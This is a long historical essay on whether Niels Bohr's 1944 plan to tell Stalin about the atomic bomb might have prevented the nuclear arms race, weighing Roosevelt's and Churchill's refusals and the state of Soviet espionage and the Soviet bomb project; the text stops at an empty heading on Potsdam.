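# Could Niels Bohr's 1944 proposal have prevented the nuclear arms race? The historians' debate

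## What did Bohr ask for in 1944, and what answer did he get?

Niels Bohr (1885–1962) was a Danish physicist whose 1913 theory of the atom helped found quantum physics. During the Second World War he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs with British participation. In 1944 he tried to persuade President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill to speak to their ally Joseph Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it. They refused. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union then built up nuclear arsenals against each other for decades. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt and Churchill missed a real chance to prevent this arms race.

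The historians disagree about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. Judging it requires knowing what Bohr wanted, which people misunderstood from the start. He proposed an early, confidential approach to Stalin about the bomb's existence and future control, without handing over technical secrets. He had in mind international control, with states placing atomic materials, plants and weapons under rules and inspection they had agreed together.

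### From Copenhagen to Los Alamos

Bohr stayed in Copenhagen after Germany occupied Denmark in 1940. Early in 1943 the British secretly invited him to work in Britain. According to Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Bohr declined because he did not believe that anyone could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. In late September he had to flee to Sweden, as did thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent. Three weeks later the Royal Air Force flew him to England in the bomb bay of an unarmed Mosquito. His oxygen headgear did not fit, and he passed out on the way.

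In England the physicist James Chadwick told him what the Allies were doing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, described Bohr's reaction in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books. There was a great plant for separating uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge, there were reactors for making plutonium at Hanford, and there was a secret place in New Mexico to make the bombs themselves. To Bohr it all seemed "completely fantastic". He now swung the other way and thought that a bomb might be ready within months. (The first test was in fact twenty-one months off.)

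Bohr agreed to join the project as a member of the British team. He also began talking with Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, about what would come after the war. Anderson oversaw Britain's atomic bomb work, code-named Tube Alloys. Late in 1943 Bohr went to the United States, and he spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question there was "Is it really big enough?", presumably meaning big enough to force nations to deal with one another differently. On 16 February 1944 Bohr put his ideas in a letter to Anderson. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) identifies the letter as the first sketch of a wartime effort to bring the atom under international control.

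### Why Bohr thought the approach had to come early

Bohr wrote two memoranda on the subject, one dated 3 July 1944 and meant for Roosevelt, the other dated 24 March 1945. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long passages from both. He chose the passages himself, and he did not name the Soviet Union in any of them. But he wrote of nations with "conflicting attitudes towards social and economic problems". In a 1964 talk, later edited by Meade (2023) in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that Bohr had Russia in mind.

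Bohr argued that there was no basic secret to keep, because scientists of many countries had worked out the principles of atomic energy in the open before the war. The project was immense, but it had taken less effort than anyone had expected, and the people working on it kept finding easier ways to make the materials and to increase their effects. In time, Bohr thought, any great industrial nation could do the same. Oppenheimer remarked that Bohr had expected this to become easier than it did. In a letter to Roosevelt of 7 September 1944, which Soviet editors reprinted in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), Bohr added that other countries had already made preparations, that any leak about American success had probably spurred them on, and that the victors would all share in whatever German scientists had learned.

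Bohr had visited the Soviet Union in 1934 and had close friends among its physicists. Oppenheimer wrote that Bohr was "quite certain" the alliance with Moscow would not outlast the war as things stood. Two hostile powers that could each build the weapon would then race to do so. Graham Farmelo, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, credits Bohr with being the first to see clearly that building the bomb without telling the Soviet ally would almost certainly lead to an arms race.

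In July 1944 Bohr warned only that waiting until the weapon was finished to propose controls might forfeit a unique opportunity. By March 1945 he had a more specific reason for acting early. He wrote that an early offer to control the bomb could pass for friendly advice, but once the bomb was nearly ready the same offer would have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", and no great nation would give in to that.

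Bohr also believed that the bomb could improve relations between states. This is the easiest step in his argument to doubt, because control would require governments to open their factories and military preparations to one another. They would never do that without great mutual trust, which did not exist in 1944. Bohr argued that the shared danger gave everyone a motive to build it. In the July memorandum he held that the bomb required a new approach to international relations and should also "facilitate" one. The argument is nearly circular, since it relies on agreement to create the trust that agreement requires. Bohr hoped to get around this problem with a first step that required very little sacrifice.

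### What he proposed

In July 1944 Bohr called for "an early initiative" from the side that had the lead, beginning with talks in which the allied governments would ask one another what concessions each would make towards a system of control. He thought this was the only way any of them could test whether the others were sincere. In March 1945 he suggested a more limited start. Preliminary talks need only raise the question of how each partner would act if atomic physics, whose outlines everyone knew, advanced far enough to call for exceptional measures. A statesman could ask that without describing any atomic plant. Scientists who had known one another before the war might make the first, non-committal contact.

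Taken literally, a hypothetical question of this kind would not have confirmed that a bomb project existed. But Aaserud writes that Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, and in a 1948 memorandum Bohr described the wartime aim as "making all partners aware of the actual situation". Bohr most likely saw the hypothetical question as a first step, after which the Allies would disclose the project.

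If the talks went well, the governments would negotiate the control system itself. Bohr wanted universal access to scientific discoveries and international supervision of every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military. A standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, would follow new developments and recommend changes to the rules. He thought inspection would be manageable, "provided only that the right of supervision is guaranteed", because making the active materials takes an unusual, large-scale effort. In return, each state would receive a guarantee of common security and a part in the industrial use of atomic energy. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr knew that accepting supervision would be a major concession for Stalin's Soviet Union, and this was one of his reasons for wanting to consult Moscow so early.

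Bohr proposed telling Stalin that the bomb project existed, which would have disclosed one fact and opened a negotiation. Readers have often confused this with two more drastic ideas, sharing technical secrets and announcing the bomb to the world. Sharing secrets would have helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner, and Bohr did not ask for that as a first step. A public announcement would have informed Germany and Japan in the middle of the war. A writer in CERN Courier says Bohr urged the Allies to share "the technology" openly with all nations, and also wrongly places his talk with Roosevelt before his talk with Churchill. The mistake about technology is understandable, since Bohr did want scientific knowledge to circulate freely eventually, under inspection and with guarantees. His plan also left the public announcement until late. He hoped that when the world learned of the weapon,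 governments could say at the same time that it had helped them lay a foundation for peace.

Bohr's proposal served a larger aim, which he came to call an "open world". In July 1944 he wrote of openness about industry and military preparations as a concession states would have to make to be safe from secret bomb-making. By 1948 and 1950 he was presenting openness as the goal. Social conditions, technical enterprises and armaments in every country would be common knowledge, so that nations would gain influence by what they contributed to others. Oppenheimer wrote that Bohr allowed for personal privacy, but not for anything that might threaten the security of the world. His belief in openness set him apart from other campaigners. Aaserud notes that he refused to join the Stockholm Appeal of 1950 for the abolition of nuclear weapons, insisting that any approach had to start from a full exchange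 of information.

### The approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr needed both Roosevelt and Churchill to agree, because the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) allowed either leader to block an approach to Stalin. They had signed it on 19 August, about two months before Bohr reached England. In it, the two governments promised not to pass any information about Tube Alloys to third parties "except by mutual consent". They also promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent.

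Bohr approached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to the President, whom he already knew. Once Bohr realised that Frankfurter had heard of the project in general terms, he explained his worries about the post-war world. Early in 1944 Frankfurter took them to Roosevelt. He returned with the encouraging message that the President hoped to work out with Churchill how to handle the matter, and asked Bohr to carry this message to London.

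When Bohr arrived in April, a letter from Peter Kapitza was waiting for him at the Soviet embassy. Kapitza was a Russian physicist who had worked for years in Cambridge until the Soviet authorities stopped him from leaving the Soviet Union in 1934. He had heard of Bohr's escape and invited him to work in the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed that this might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and they drafted the reply together. Bohr thanked Kapitza warmly, declined for the time being, and explained his travels as preparation for scientific cooperation after the war. Although Bohr had been open with the British about the letter, it later counted against him.

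Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, after several senior British officials had worked privately to arrange it. Sir Henry Dale, the President of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr would fail because of his "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper". Churchill was preoccupied with the coming invasion of France, and spent much of the half-hour talking to his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, about other things. When Bohr asked at the end whether he might write to him, Churchill replied, in Hymans's account, that he would be honoured to receive a letter, "but not about politics". Bohr said afterwards that Churchill had "scolded us like two schoolboys".

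The letter went out on 22 May. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) wrote mostly about the scale of the American plants and the good relations between British and American scientists. He mentioned "an eventual competition about the formidable weapon" and the problem of control, and he passed on Frankfurter's message about the President. He did not mention the Soviet Union or suggest talking to it. Oppenheimer knew of no reply. Churchill may well never have heard or read the proposal from Bohr himself.

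Roosevelt was easier to reach. Back in America, Bohr wrote the eight-page July memorandum, and Frankfurter passed it on. On 26 August the President met Bohr for a long conversation, expressed strong appreciation of his ideas, and promised to raise them with Churchill at their coming Quebec conference. How much Roosevelt meant by this is disputed. Bohr left greatly encouraged, and in his letter of 7 September he suggested again that scientists' old friendships might help to prepare the ground, "with entire regard to security". Oppenheimer suspected that this letter harmed Bohr. A reader already uneasy about leaks could take it as an offer to talk to the Russians.

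### The refusal at Hyde Park

After Quebec the two leaders went to Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, where they initialled a short note, the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. Its heading is dated 18 September 1944, but Churchill's private secretary wrote "actually 19th" beside it. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit records that Roosevelt, as was his custom, kept no minutes, so historians have to infer the discussion from the note's clauses.

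In the first clause, the leaders rejected the idea "that the world should be informed" about Tube Alloys so that states could agree on how to control and use it. They ordered "the utmost secrecy" to continue. When a bomb was ready they might, "after mature consideration", use it against Japan. Churchill sent the Americans a photocopy of this clause in 1945 with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. In the second clause, the leaders agreed that full Anglo-American collaboration, military and commercial, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. The third clause, which appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) but not in the American official edition, concerned Bohr himself. The leaders wanted enquiries into his activities and steps to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

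Churchill went further in a note to Cherwell, writing that Bohr should be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". He objected to Bohr's correspondence with Kapitza and, to a lesser extent, his talks with Frankfurter, who had no formal clearance. Cherwell, Anderson and others soon persuaded Churchill that Bohr was no threat. But Bohr never spoke to Roosevelt again, and he never got the meeting he wanted with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt read the memorandum of March 1945 before he died that April.

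Oppenheimer thought the leaders had turned down something Bohr never proposed. They refused to tell the world about the bomb, but "That was not Bohr's suggestion", he wrote in The New York Review of Books. Bohr had wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, and would have delayed any public statement until the governments had reached an understanding and a bomb actually existed. There is good evidence that his ideas had become garbled at the highest levels of government. On 22 September Roosevelt discussed him at the White House with Cherwell and with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) summed up Bohr's views, as he understood them, as immediate disclosure and use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, along with post-war control by the British and Americans, an idea close to the opposite of what Bohr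 wanted.

The misunderstanding may not have changed the outcome, though. Roosevelt had received Bohr's July memorandum and talked with him at length, so he at least could have understood the proposal correctly. Roosevelt and Churchill also ordered the utmost secrecy and worried most about leaks to the Russians, so they were very unlikely to send an envoy to Stalin. Oppenheimer shows that they described the proposal wrongly, but not that they would have accepted an accurate description.

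### What would have had to go right

For Bohr's proposal to have prevented the arms race, three steps would have had to succeed. Roosevelt and Churchill would both have had to agree to the approach. Stalin would then have had to accept limits and inspection on his own territory. The resulting control agreement would have had to last through changes of government, new discoveries and the first suspicion of cheating. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would have had one chance in eight. Those odds are only an illustration, but they show how a historian can think each step possible and the outcome unlikely. Oppenheimer admired Bohr but saw nothing hopeful in Stalin's record.

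Much also depends on whether success means preventing the race, slowing it or limiting it. Preventing it would mean that the Soviet Union never built a bomb and that the Americans gave up theirs to international control. Slowing it would mean a later Soviet bomb, or less hurried programmes on both sides. Limiting it would mean that both countries still armed themselves but stopped at smaller arsenals, perhaps without the hydrogen bomb. Bohr wanted to prevent the race, and wrote in July 1944 of "forestalling a fateful competition". Slowing or limiting it would have required less of Stalin, who might have refused inspectors and still felt less need to hurry. A historian can therefore argue that an early approach would have eased Soviet suspicion without showing that it would have stopped the Soviet bomb.

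## Could Roosevelt and Churchill have said yes?

The answer depends mostly on Roosevelt. Churchill snubbed Bohr in person and, throughout 1944, opposed telling Stalin about the bomb. Roosevelt seemed to agree with Bohr in August, then signed the refusal at Hyde Park less than four weeks later. If Roosevelt meant what he told Bohr, Churchill probably talked him out of it, and a more willing prime minister might have led to an approach to Moscow. If Roosevelt was only being agreeable, Churchill's consent would have made little difference.

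### Was Roosevelt sincere?

The evidence that Roosevelt was receptive comes from Frankfurter and Bohr, the two men who most wanted him to agree. Frankfurter talked to him about the bomb for an hour and a half and left sure that Roosevelt was "plainly impressed". Roosevelt told him that the problem "worried him to death". Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, counted perhaps four such conversations in 1944, three with Frankfurter and one with Bohr. He named two historians who believed that Roosevelt was sincere in these conversations and then reversed himself at Hyde Park: James MacGregor Burns, a biographer of the President, and Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British atomic project. Frankfurter's account needs some caution because he gave it in a letter of 18 April 1945, about a year after the talk and six days after Roosevelt's death.

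Bernstein thought that Roosevelt was practising "genial deception", as he often did with visitors. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, recalls Eleanor Roosevelt's warning that her husband left people thinking he had agreed with them when often he had not. Roosevelt's private views are hard to recover because, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he kept no diary and rarely explained himself. Bernstein therefore judged him by his conduct, asking whether he acted on Bohr's ideas, discussed them with his advisers, or moved in the opposite direction.

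Bernstein found no action by Roosevelt on the plan, and no sign that he ever discussed it with interest with any associate. Roosevelt had an obvious opportunity to do so on 22 September 1944, when he talked about Bohr with Cherwell and Bush. According to Bush, Roosevelt was worried about security and wanted to know how much Bohr had learned, whether people trusted him, and how Frankfurter "happened to know anything about the subject whatever". Bush also got the impression that Roosevelt had pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. This is very hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's story that the president was worried to death, so unless Bush or Frankfurter misunderstood him, Roosevelt misled at least one of them.

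Roosevelt also took steps in the opposite direction. On 13 June 1944, after hearing of Bohr's ideas but before meeting him, he signed an agreement with Churchill to seek joint control of uranium and thorium, the ores thought necessary for a bomb. The two governments set up a trust to buy mineral rights around the world. The Nuclear Museum writes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was looking for allies to help deny ore to the Soviet Union and other countries. In September Roosevelt backed Churchill's demand to have Bohr watched, and Bernstein adds that he "called for an investigation" into how Frankfurter had learned of the project. This last item is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in Bernstein's source, a memorandum by Bush, Roosevelt merely asks the question and Bush offers an answer on the spot. The ore agreement is ambiguous too, since a president who meant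 to bargain with Stalin over control would also have wanted the ore.

Roosevelt's behaviour before anyone told him about Bohr is better evidence. In December 1942 he restricted the exchange of atomic research with Britain, partly because he believed, wrongly, that a treaty obliged the British to share American secrets with the Soviet Union. He relented in the summer of 1943, after Churchill assured him that Britain would not even tell the Soviets that the research existed. The refusal at Hyde Park therefore continued a policy nearly two years old. Bernstein concluded that Burns and Gowing were explaining the wrong thing, and that the puzzle was why Roosevelt had talked differently to two visitors.

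"Deception" may credit Roosevelt with too definite a plan, however. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of 25 September, Bush (1944) wrote that the President seemed to have "thought the matter only part way through". Two days earlier, in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush had complained that Roosevelt was discussing post-war atomic relations with the British without first consulting his own advisers, much as he had done before the Quebec Agreement. James Conant, Bush's deputy, believed that Roosevelt had "only fleeting interest in the atom". Wellerstein disagrees, noting that Roosevelt followed the project's diplomacy closely and knew about the efforts to corner the world's uranium. For Bohr the practical result was much the same. An inattentive president might have been easier to persuade than a deceitful one, but someone would still have had to get him to think the matter through.

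The best evidence against Bernstein is in one of his own footnotes. On 9 March 1945 Roosevelt told Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, that "the time had come to tell them", meaning the Soviets, how far the work had gone. King understood him to imply that Churchill was blocking this because of later commercial uses. Bernstein did not believe it, because Churchill had often said that he cared mainly about the bomb's military power, and the Quebec Agreement already allowed the President to limit Britain's commercial rights. He thought that either King had misunderstood or Roosevelt was being disingenuous. Hymans counts King among the sympathisers with international control, so King, like other visitors, may have heard what he wanted to hear from Roosevelt.

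The historian Martin Sherwin read Roosevelt much as Bernstein did. In a 1973 article he wrote that if the bomb's effect on relations with Moscow really worried Roosevelt to death, "he took no action to remove the potential danger". Bernstein quoted the line with approval and called Sherwin's interpretation similar to his own. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found Sherwin's Roosevelt "more Machiavellian" than the usual partisan portraits. Both historians thought Roosevelt was deliberately keeping the bomb from Stalin, so any disagreement between them over Bohr's proposal is about what would have happened if Roosevelt had told Stalin about it.

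### The price of telling Stalin

Roosevelt kept up the secrecy although he knew it was failing. On 9 September 1943 Stimson told him that spies were "already getting information about vital secrets and sending them to Russia". When they discussed the subject again on 30 and 31 December 1944, Roosevelt said that he too was worried about how much the Soviets knew. Stimson believed they "had not yet gotten any real knowledge" of the work. He did not expect the secret to last, but he wanted to tell them nothing until the Americans were sure of "a real quid pro quo" for the information. Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. Groves recorded that nobody at the meeting on 30 December was interested in bringing Russia in, "at least at this time".

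They did not discuss what concession to ask for. Stimson's condition also reversed Bohr's plan, in which talks would come first and lead to concessions. It is hard to see how Stalin could have offered concessions in exchange for information about a project when nobody would admit to him that it existed.

Bernstein admitted that there was no direct evidence of why Roosevelt did not at least formally notify Stalin of a project Stalin already knew about. He conjectured that Roosevelt and Stimson probably feared that formal disclosure would lead to Soviet questions, and then to demands for a share in the project that they were not prepared to handle. As long as the project stayed officially secret, the Soviets could not raise it without admitting to espionage.

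Kimball (2022), in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship*, also suspects that Roosevelt feared a demand for access. He quotes Churchill's later remark that Stalin could have thanked the Americans for the news and asked to send an expert the next morning. Kimball thinks Roosevelt probably also did not want to boast about an untested weapon, and describes him as putting off decisions until he had to make them. He doubts that Roosevelt was saving the bomb for a confrontation, because that fits badly with Roosevelt's steady efforts to win Soviet trust. Bernstein thought Roosevelt would probably have gone on to practise atomic diplomacy, using possession of the bomb as an open or implied threat in negotiations, but called this speculative.

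The fear that the Soviets would demand access was reasonable, and it is a serious objection to Bohr's plan to disclose the project but not its technical details. Kimball points out that telling the Soviets about the project and then refusing to share the details would have raised Stalin's suspicions and might have started a quarrel. Bohr could have replied that Stalin was already suspicious because of what his spies had told him, and that American and British silence was making him more so.

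In February 1945 Roosevelt met Stalin at Yalta and did not mention the bomb. He had his last talk with Stimson on 15 March. Stimson (1947) printed his diary entry for that day in *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*. In the entry, Stimson described two schools of thought about the future, one favouring "secret close-in attempted control" by those who already had the project and the other favouring international control based on freedom of science and of access. He wrote that he told Roosevelt they had to settle the matter before using the first bomb, and that Roosevelt agreed.

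Roosevelt thus accepted a deadline without making a choice. He also appears not to have told Stimson that he had initialled a rejection of Bohr's approach to international control at Hyde Park in September. According to Bernstein, American officials did not see the document until late June because someone had misfiled it, misled by the code name "Tube Alloys". Stimson was therefore treating the question as open when the President had already answered it on paper. Roosevelt may have changed his mind since September, but if so he did not tell Stimson that either. He died on 12 April. Bernstein allowed that if Roosevelt had lived, he might eventually have moved towards international control in return for a concession, perhaps over Eastern Europe.

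### Churchill against his own officials

Agreement was closer on the British side than it looked from Washington. Using British archives, Hymans showed that nearly all the senior men who knew about the bomb wanted Churchill to consider international control early. They included Anderson, Cherwell, Dale, Lord Halifax (the ambassador in Washington) and Jan Smuts (the South African leader and a close confidant of Churchill). Anderson may have started Bohr thinking about international control. In his letter of February 1944, Bohr wrote that such problems had "continually been in my mind" since Anderson had confided his own concern. Halifax and his deputy, Sir Ronald Campbell, then "had to do a lot of work" with Bohr in Washington before they understood him.

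Anderson wrote to Churchill on 21 March 1944 that in the long run there would be either international control or an arms race with the Soviet Union. He asked Churchill to brief the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the Chiefs of Staff, and to have the Foreign Secretary organise a study of control. He also cautiously suggested inviting the Russians "in the near future" to help design the scheme, and noted that Cherwell fully supported him. Churchill refused with little explanation. He wrote "What can they do about it?" beside the request to brief more people, and refused again in April.

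The officials waited until then to send Bohr to see Churchill. Smuts and Dale wrote letters of introduction, and Cherwell came to the meeting to show that Bohr was not speaking only for himself. When the meeting failed, they helped Bohr reach Roosevelt, hoping the President would press the idea on Churchill. Hymans calls Bohr's diplomacy "carefully stage-managed", which goes a little too far, since Bohr and Frankfurter had got the idea to Roosevelt before Churchill met Bohr. But the officials certainly controlled Bohr's movements. After Hyde Park they stopped promoting his cause. In July 1945 Anderson decided to keep him in London "until after the weapon has been used", and Bohr found that nobody could arrange him a flight to America.

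Churchill's reasons are harder to establish, because he gave few. Sherwin and Bernstein held that he wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union after the war. Hymans argues that he barely understood its importance until 22 July 1945, when he read the full report of the first test. In 1941 he had said he was "quite content with the existing explosives". In the spring of 1945 he took nearly three weeks to comment on the American request for British consent to use the bomb, and almost another month to return the draft reply. On this reading, he valued the project chiefly as a step towards permanent union between Britain and the United States, and bringing in anyone else would have spoiled it. He wrote to Cherwell in May 1944 that "our associations with the United States must be permanent".

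A draft of March 1945 counts against Hymans's account. In it, Churchill wrote that even six months' delay in disclosure would matter "should it come to a show-down with Russia". Hymans attributes the language to Churchill's loathing of the French leader Charles de Gaulle, and notes that the final version omits the strongest claims. But Kimball reports that Cherwell had already told the Americans that Britain saw the bomb primarily as a means of restraining the Soviet Union after the war. As Churchill's scientific adviser, Cherwell is unlikely to have made that up. Churchill could easily have wanted both the American partnership and the advantage over Moscow, and either was reason enough to refuse Bohr.

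Hymans's findings make British consent look much more likely, since only Churchill had to change his mind. If he had listened to Anderson, he would at least have ordered a study, and he might have proposed a joint approach to Moscow during 1944. Roosevelt would still have had to accept it. He was already determined to keep the Soviets out at a time when he suspected the British of being too open with them, so he is very unlikely to have got the idea from Churchill. Hymans concedes that Anderson and his colleagues may have been wrong to think they could influence Washington.

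Bohr and his backers would have found some allies among American officials. Bush told Stimson on 25 September 1944 that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviet Union to start a secret effort of its own and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He thought an international agreement "most certainly ought to be explored", and Stimson agreed. James Hershberg, Conant's biographer, suggests that Bohr might have been received much more warmly if he had briefed Conant first. Hymans thinks this is probably right, but explains that Bohr's British backers approached the two leaders directly because Churchill insisted on keeping the matter between himself and Roosevelt.

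Going through Conant would at least have given Bush an accurate account of Bohr's ideas, and it might have brought together British and American officials who wanted much the same thing. They would still have needed Roosevelt's attention. Stimson was very pessimistic about holding it long enough to examine the subject fully, but he told Bush they ought to try anyway, even if they did no more than "make the record complete".

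## What did Stalin already know, and how did he react at Potsdam?

By the time Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, Stalin had known for well over a year that the British and Americans were working on an atomic bomb. He had also started his own project, but it was tiny, and the historian David Holloway doubts that Stalin yet understood what the bomb would mean for relations between states. The approach Bohr proposed would therefore have told Stalin little he did not know, at a time when he had committed very little to building a bomb himself.

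Holloway, a Stanford professor, published *Stalin and the Bomb* in 1994, before Russia declassified many of the Soviet bomb project's papers. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he said that the later documents would change some things in the book but not "the fundamental story".

### What the spies delivered, and when

Soviet intelligence had its first successes in London. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb would need about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium and take two or three years to build. Holloway dates the report's arrival in Moscow to October. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) describes a September message about a British committee that had met on the 16th and concluded that a bomb was possible within two years.

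Historians disagree about who supplied this material. Shamberg names Donald Maclean, a British diplomat. Holloway names John Cairncross, a civil servant, who denied it in writing. The evidence favours Holloway. Shamberg himself writes that a "Lord Henky" chaired the September meeting. This must be Lord Hankey, a government minister. Cairncross was Hankey's private secretary, according to the Nuclear Museum.

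Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who became a British subject, proved much more important. The CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957*, which contains Soviet cables that American codebreakers later deciphered, lists a message of 10 August 1941 from Soviet military intelligence in London about an interview with him. In 1943 he went to the United States with the British team to work in New York. He met his Soviet contact there five times over the next few months, according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*.

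Soviet scientists learned about the American work slowly. The first American reports reached them in about July 1943, according to Thomas Powers in The New York Review of Books in 1994. These seem to have been mostly titles and abstracts of papers from the Chicago laboratory. Enrico Fermi's team had run the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942, but three months later the Soviet scientists closest to the intelligence still thought Fermi was in New York.

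So when Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, Moscow had the British conclusion that a bomb was feasible, some papers from Chicago, and whatever Fuchs had handed over in Britain and New York. There is no sign that much had changed by 26 August, when Bohr saw Roosevelt, or by the Hyde Park meeting of 18–19 September. The spies at Los Alamos came later. The dates are in the Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1944*, a collection of deciphered cables from the Soviet station in New York:

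- Theodore Hall was a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos. On 12 November the station told Moscow that he had met one of its agents and handed over a report on the laboratory and the names of its leading staff. The Nuclear Museum dates his trip to New York to October, and Bunk, a history website, to late October. His first contact therefore came about a month after Hyde Park.
- Fuchs had moved to Los Alamos without the station knowing. It thought he had gone back to Britain, and corrected itself only in mid-November, after his sister told its courier that he had telephoned her. (The deciphered cable carries two dates, the 14th and the 16th.) He had promised to visit her at Christmas, and the station planned to meet him then.
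- David Greenglass was a soldier working at the laboratory. On 14 November the station reported that his wife had agreed to help recruit him.

Within two months of the order to prevent Bohr from leaking information to the Russians, the Soviet intelligence station was in touch with Hall and preparing to contact two other men at the same laboratory.

The most useful intelligence came later still and concerned plutonium, which is easier to obtain in quantity than highly enriched uranium. A uranium bomb can work by firing one piece of uranium into another down a tube, but plutonium would go off too early in such a device. It has to be crushed inwards by surrounding explosives, a method called implosion. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, the Princeton historian Michael Gordin said that Fuchs and Hall each passed on this crucial point. Cathcart (1996), in *Secret messages that unmasked Stalin's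 spies*, calls Hall's role "minor at best" because Fuchs knew so much more. That may underrate him, since a second source was useful when officials in Moscow suspected a trick. Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, nine months after Hyde Park.

Bohr was not one of the spies. *Special Tasks*, a 1994 book based on the memories of the Soviet intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov, accused him of helping the Soviet project. The accusation relied on Bohr's meetings in Copenhagen in November 1945 with Yakov Terletsky, a physicist working for Soviet intelligence. Powers showed that Bohr had told Danish and British intelligence about the approach beforehand, and that one of his sons sat in. Bohr kept his scientific answers to what the United States government had already published in its official history of the American project. He also used the meetings to argue for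 international control.

### The Soviet project during the war

Bohr had argued that there was no basic secret to keep, and early Soviet research supports his claim. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the British figure of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). They built on an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, one of the physicists behind the British work. The German invasion that June stopped their research.

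Georgii Flerov, a young physicist, tried to restart Soviet nuclear research. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and guessed that the work had become secret. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, or in the middle of that year, according to Shamberg. The letter probably did not decide the matter. Beria, the head of the secret police, had already prepared a letter to Stalin in March about the British research, and there were also reports of a German project.

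On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. That autumn he and Beria chose Igor Kurchatov to lead the scientific work. When Kurchatov read the MAUD report, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. On 11 February 1943 the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, formally organised the project and put Molotov, the foreign minister, in charge.

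Very little followed. The Battle of Stalingrad had only just ended, and Kurchatov doubted that he could build anything in time for the war. At the end of April 1944, less than three weeks before Bohr met Churchill, his laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Shamberg does not list Kapitza, whose invitation to Bohr had worried the British, among the laboratory's scientists. Kapitza joined the project's governing committee only in August 1945.

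Beria took over the Soviet atomic project from Molotov at the end of 1944, and the work sped up. But Holloway estimates that the project involved only about a thousand people, or perhaps fewer, in early 1945. It had hardly any uranium. In May 1945 a Soviet search party found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov later said that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

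### Having the reports and believing them

By 1945, Stalin, Beria and Molotov were well informed about the Manhattan Project but did not understand the part the bomb would soon play in international relations, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book.

One reason was that Beria distrusted his own spies. Reports from Cairncross and the other Cambridge-educated agents in Britain seemed to him too good to be true. A KGB officer later recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to draw the Soviet Union into enormous spending on work "which had no future". Shamberg writes that Stalin dismissed the first reports for the same reason. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, compares this caution with Stalin's handling of intelligence before the German invasion of 1941, when similar caution nearly led to disaster.

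Secrecy made things worse, because Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from and did not see all the intelligence himself. Powers cites a report showing that in December 1944 Kurchatov still did not know that Los Alamos existed. By then, the Soviet intelligence station in New York had been cabling Moscow about the laboratory for weeks.

The war, rather than any failure by Stalin to see the bomb's importance, probably explains why the Soviet project stayed small in 1942 and 1943. It explains less well why the project was still small in May 1945. Germany had surrendered and Fuchs was reporting from Los Alamos, yet Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for the laboratory, including support staff, and nobody had organised a serious search for uranium. If they had expected the bomb to change the balance of power within three months, they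 would surely have asked for more.

Shortly before the Potsdam Conference, Beria received a report that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July, with an expected force equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July. Holloway thinks Stalin probably saw the report before he left for Potsdam. It is unclear whether Stalin knew that the Americans meant to use the bomb on Japan. The Carnegie Quarterly summary says that Fuchs reported this, but in 2018 Holloway said that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew.

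### Potsdam, 24 July 1945

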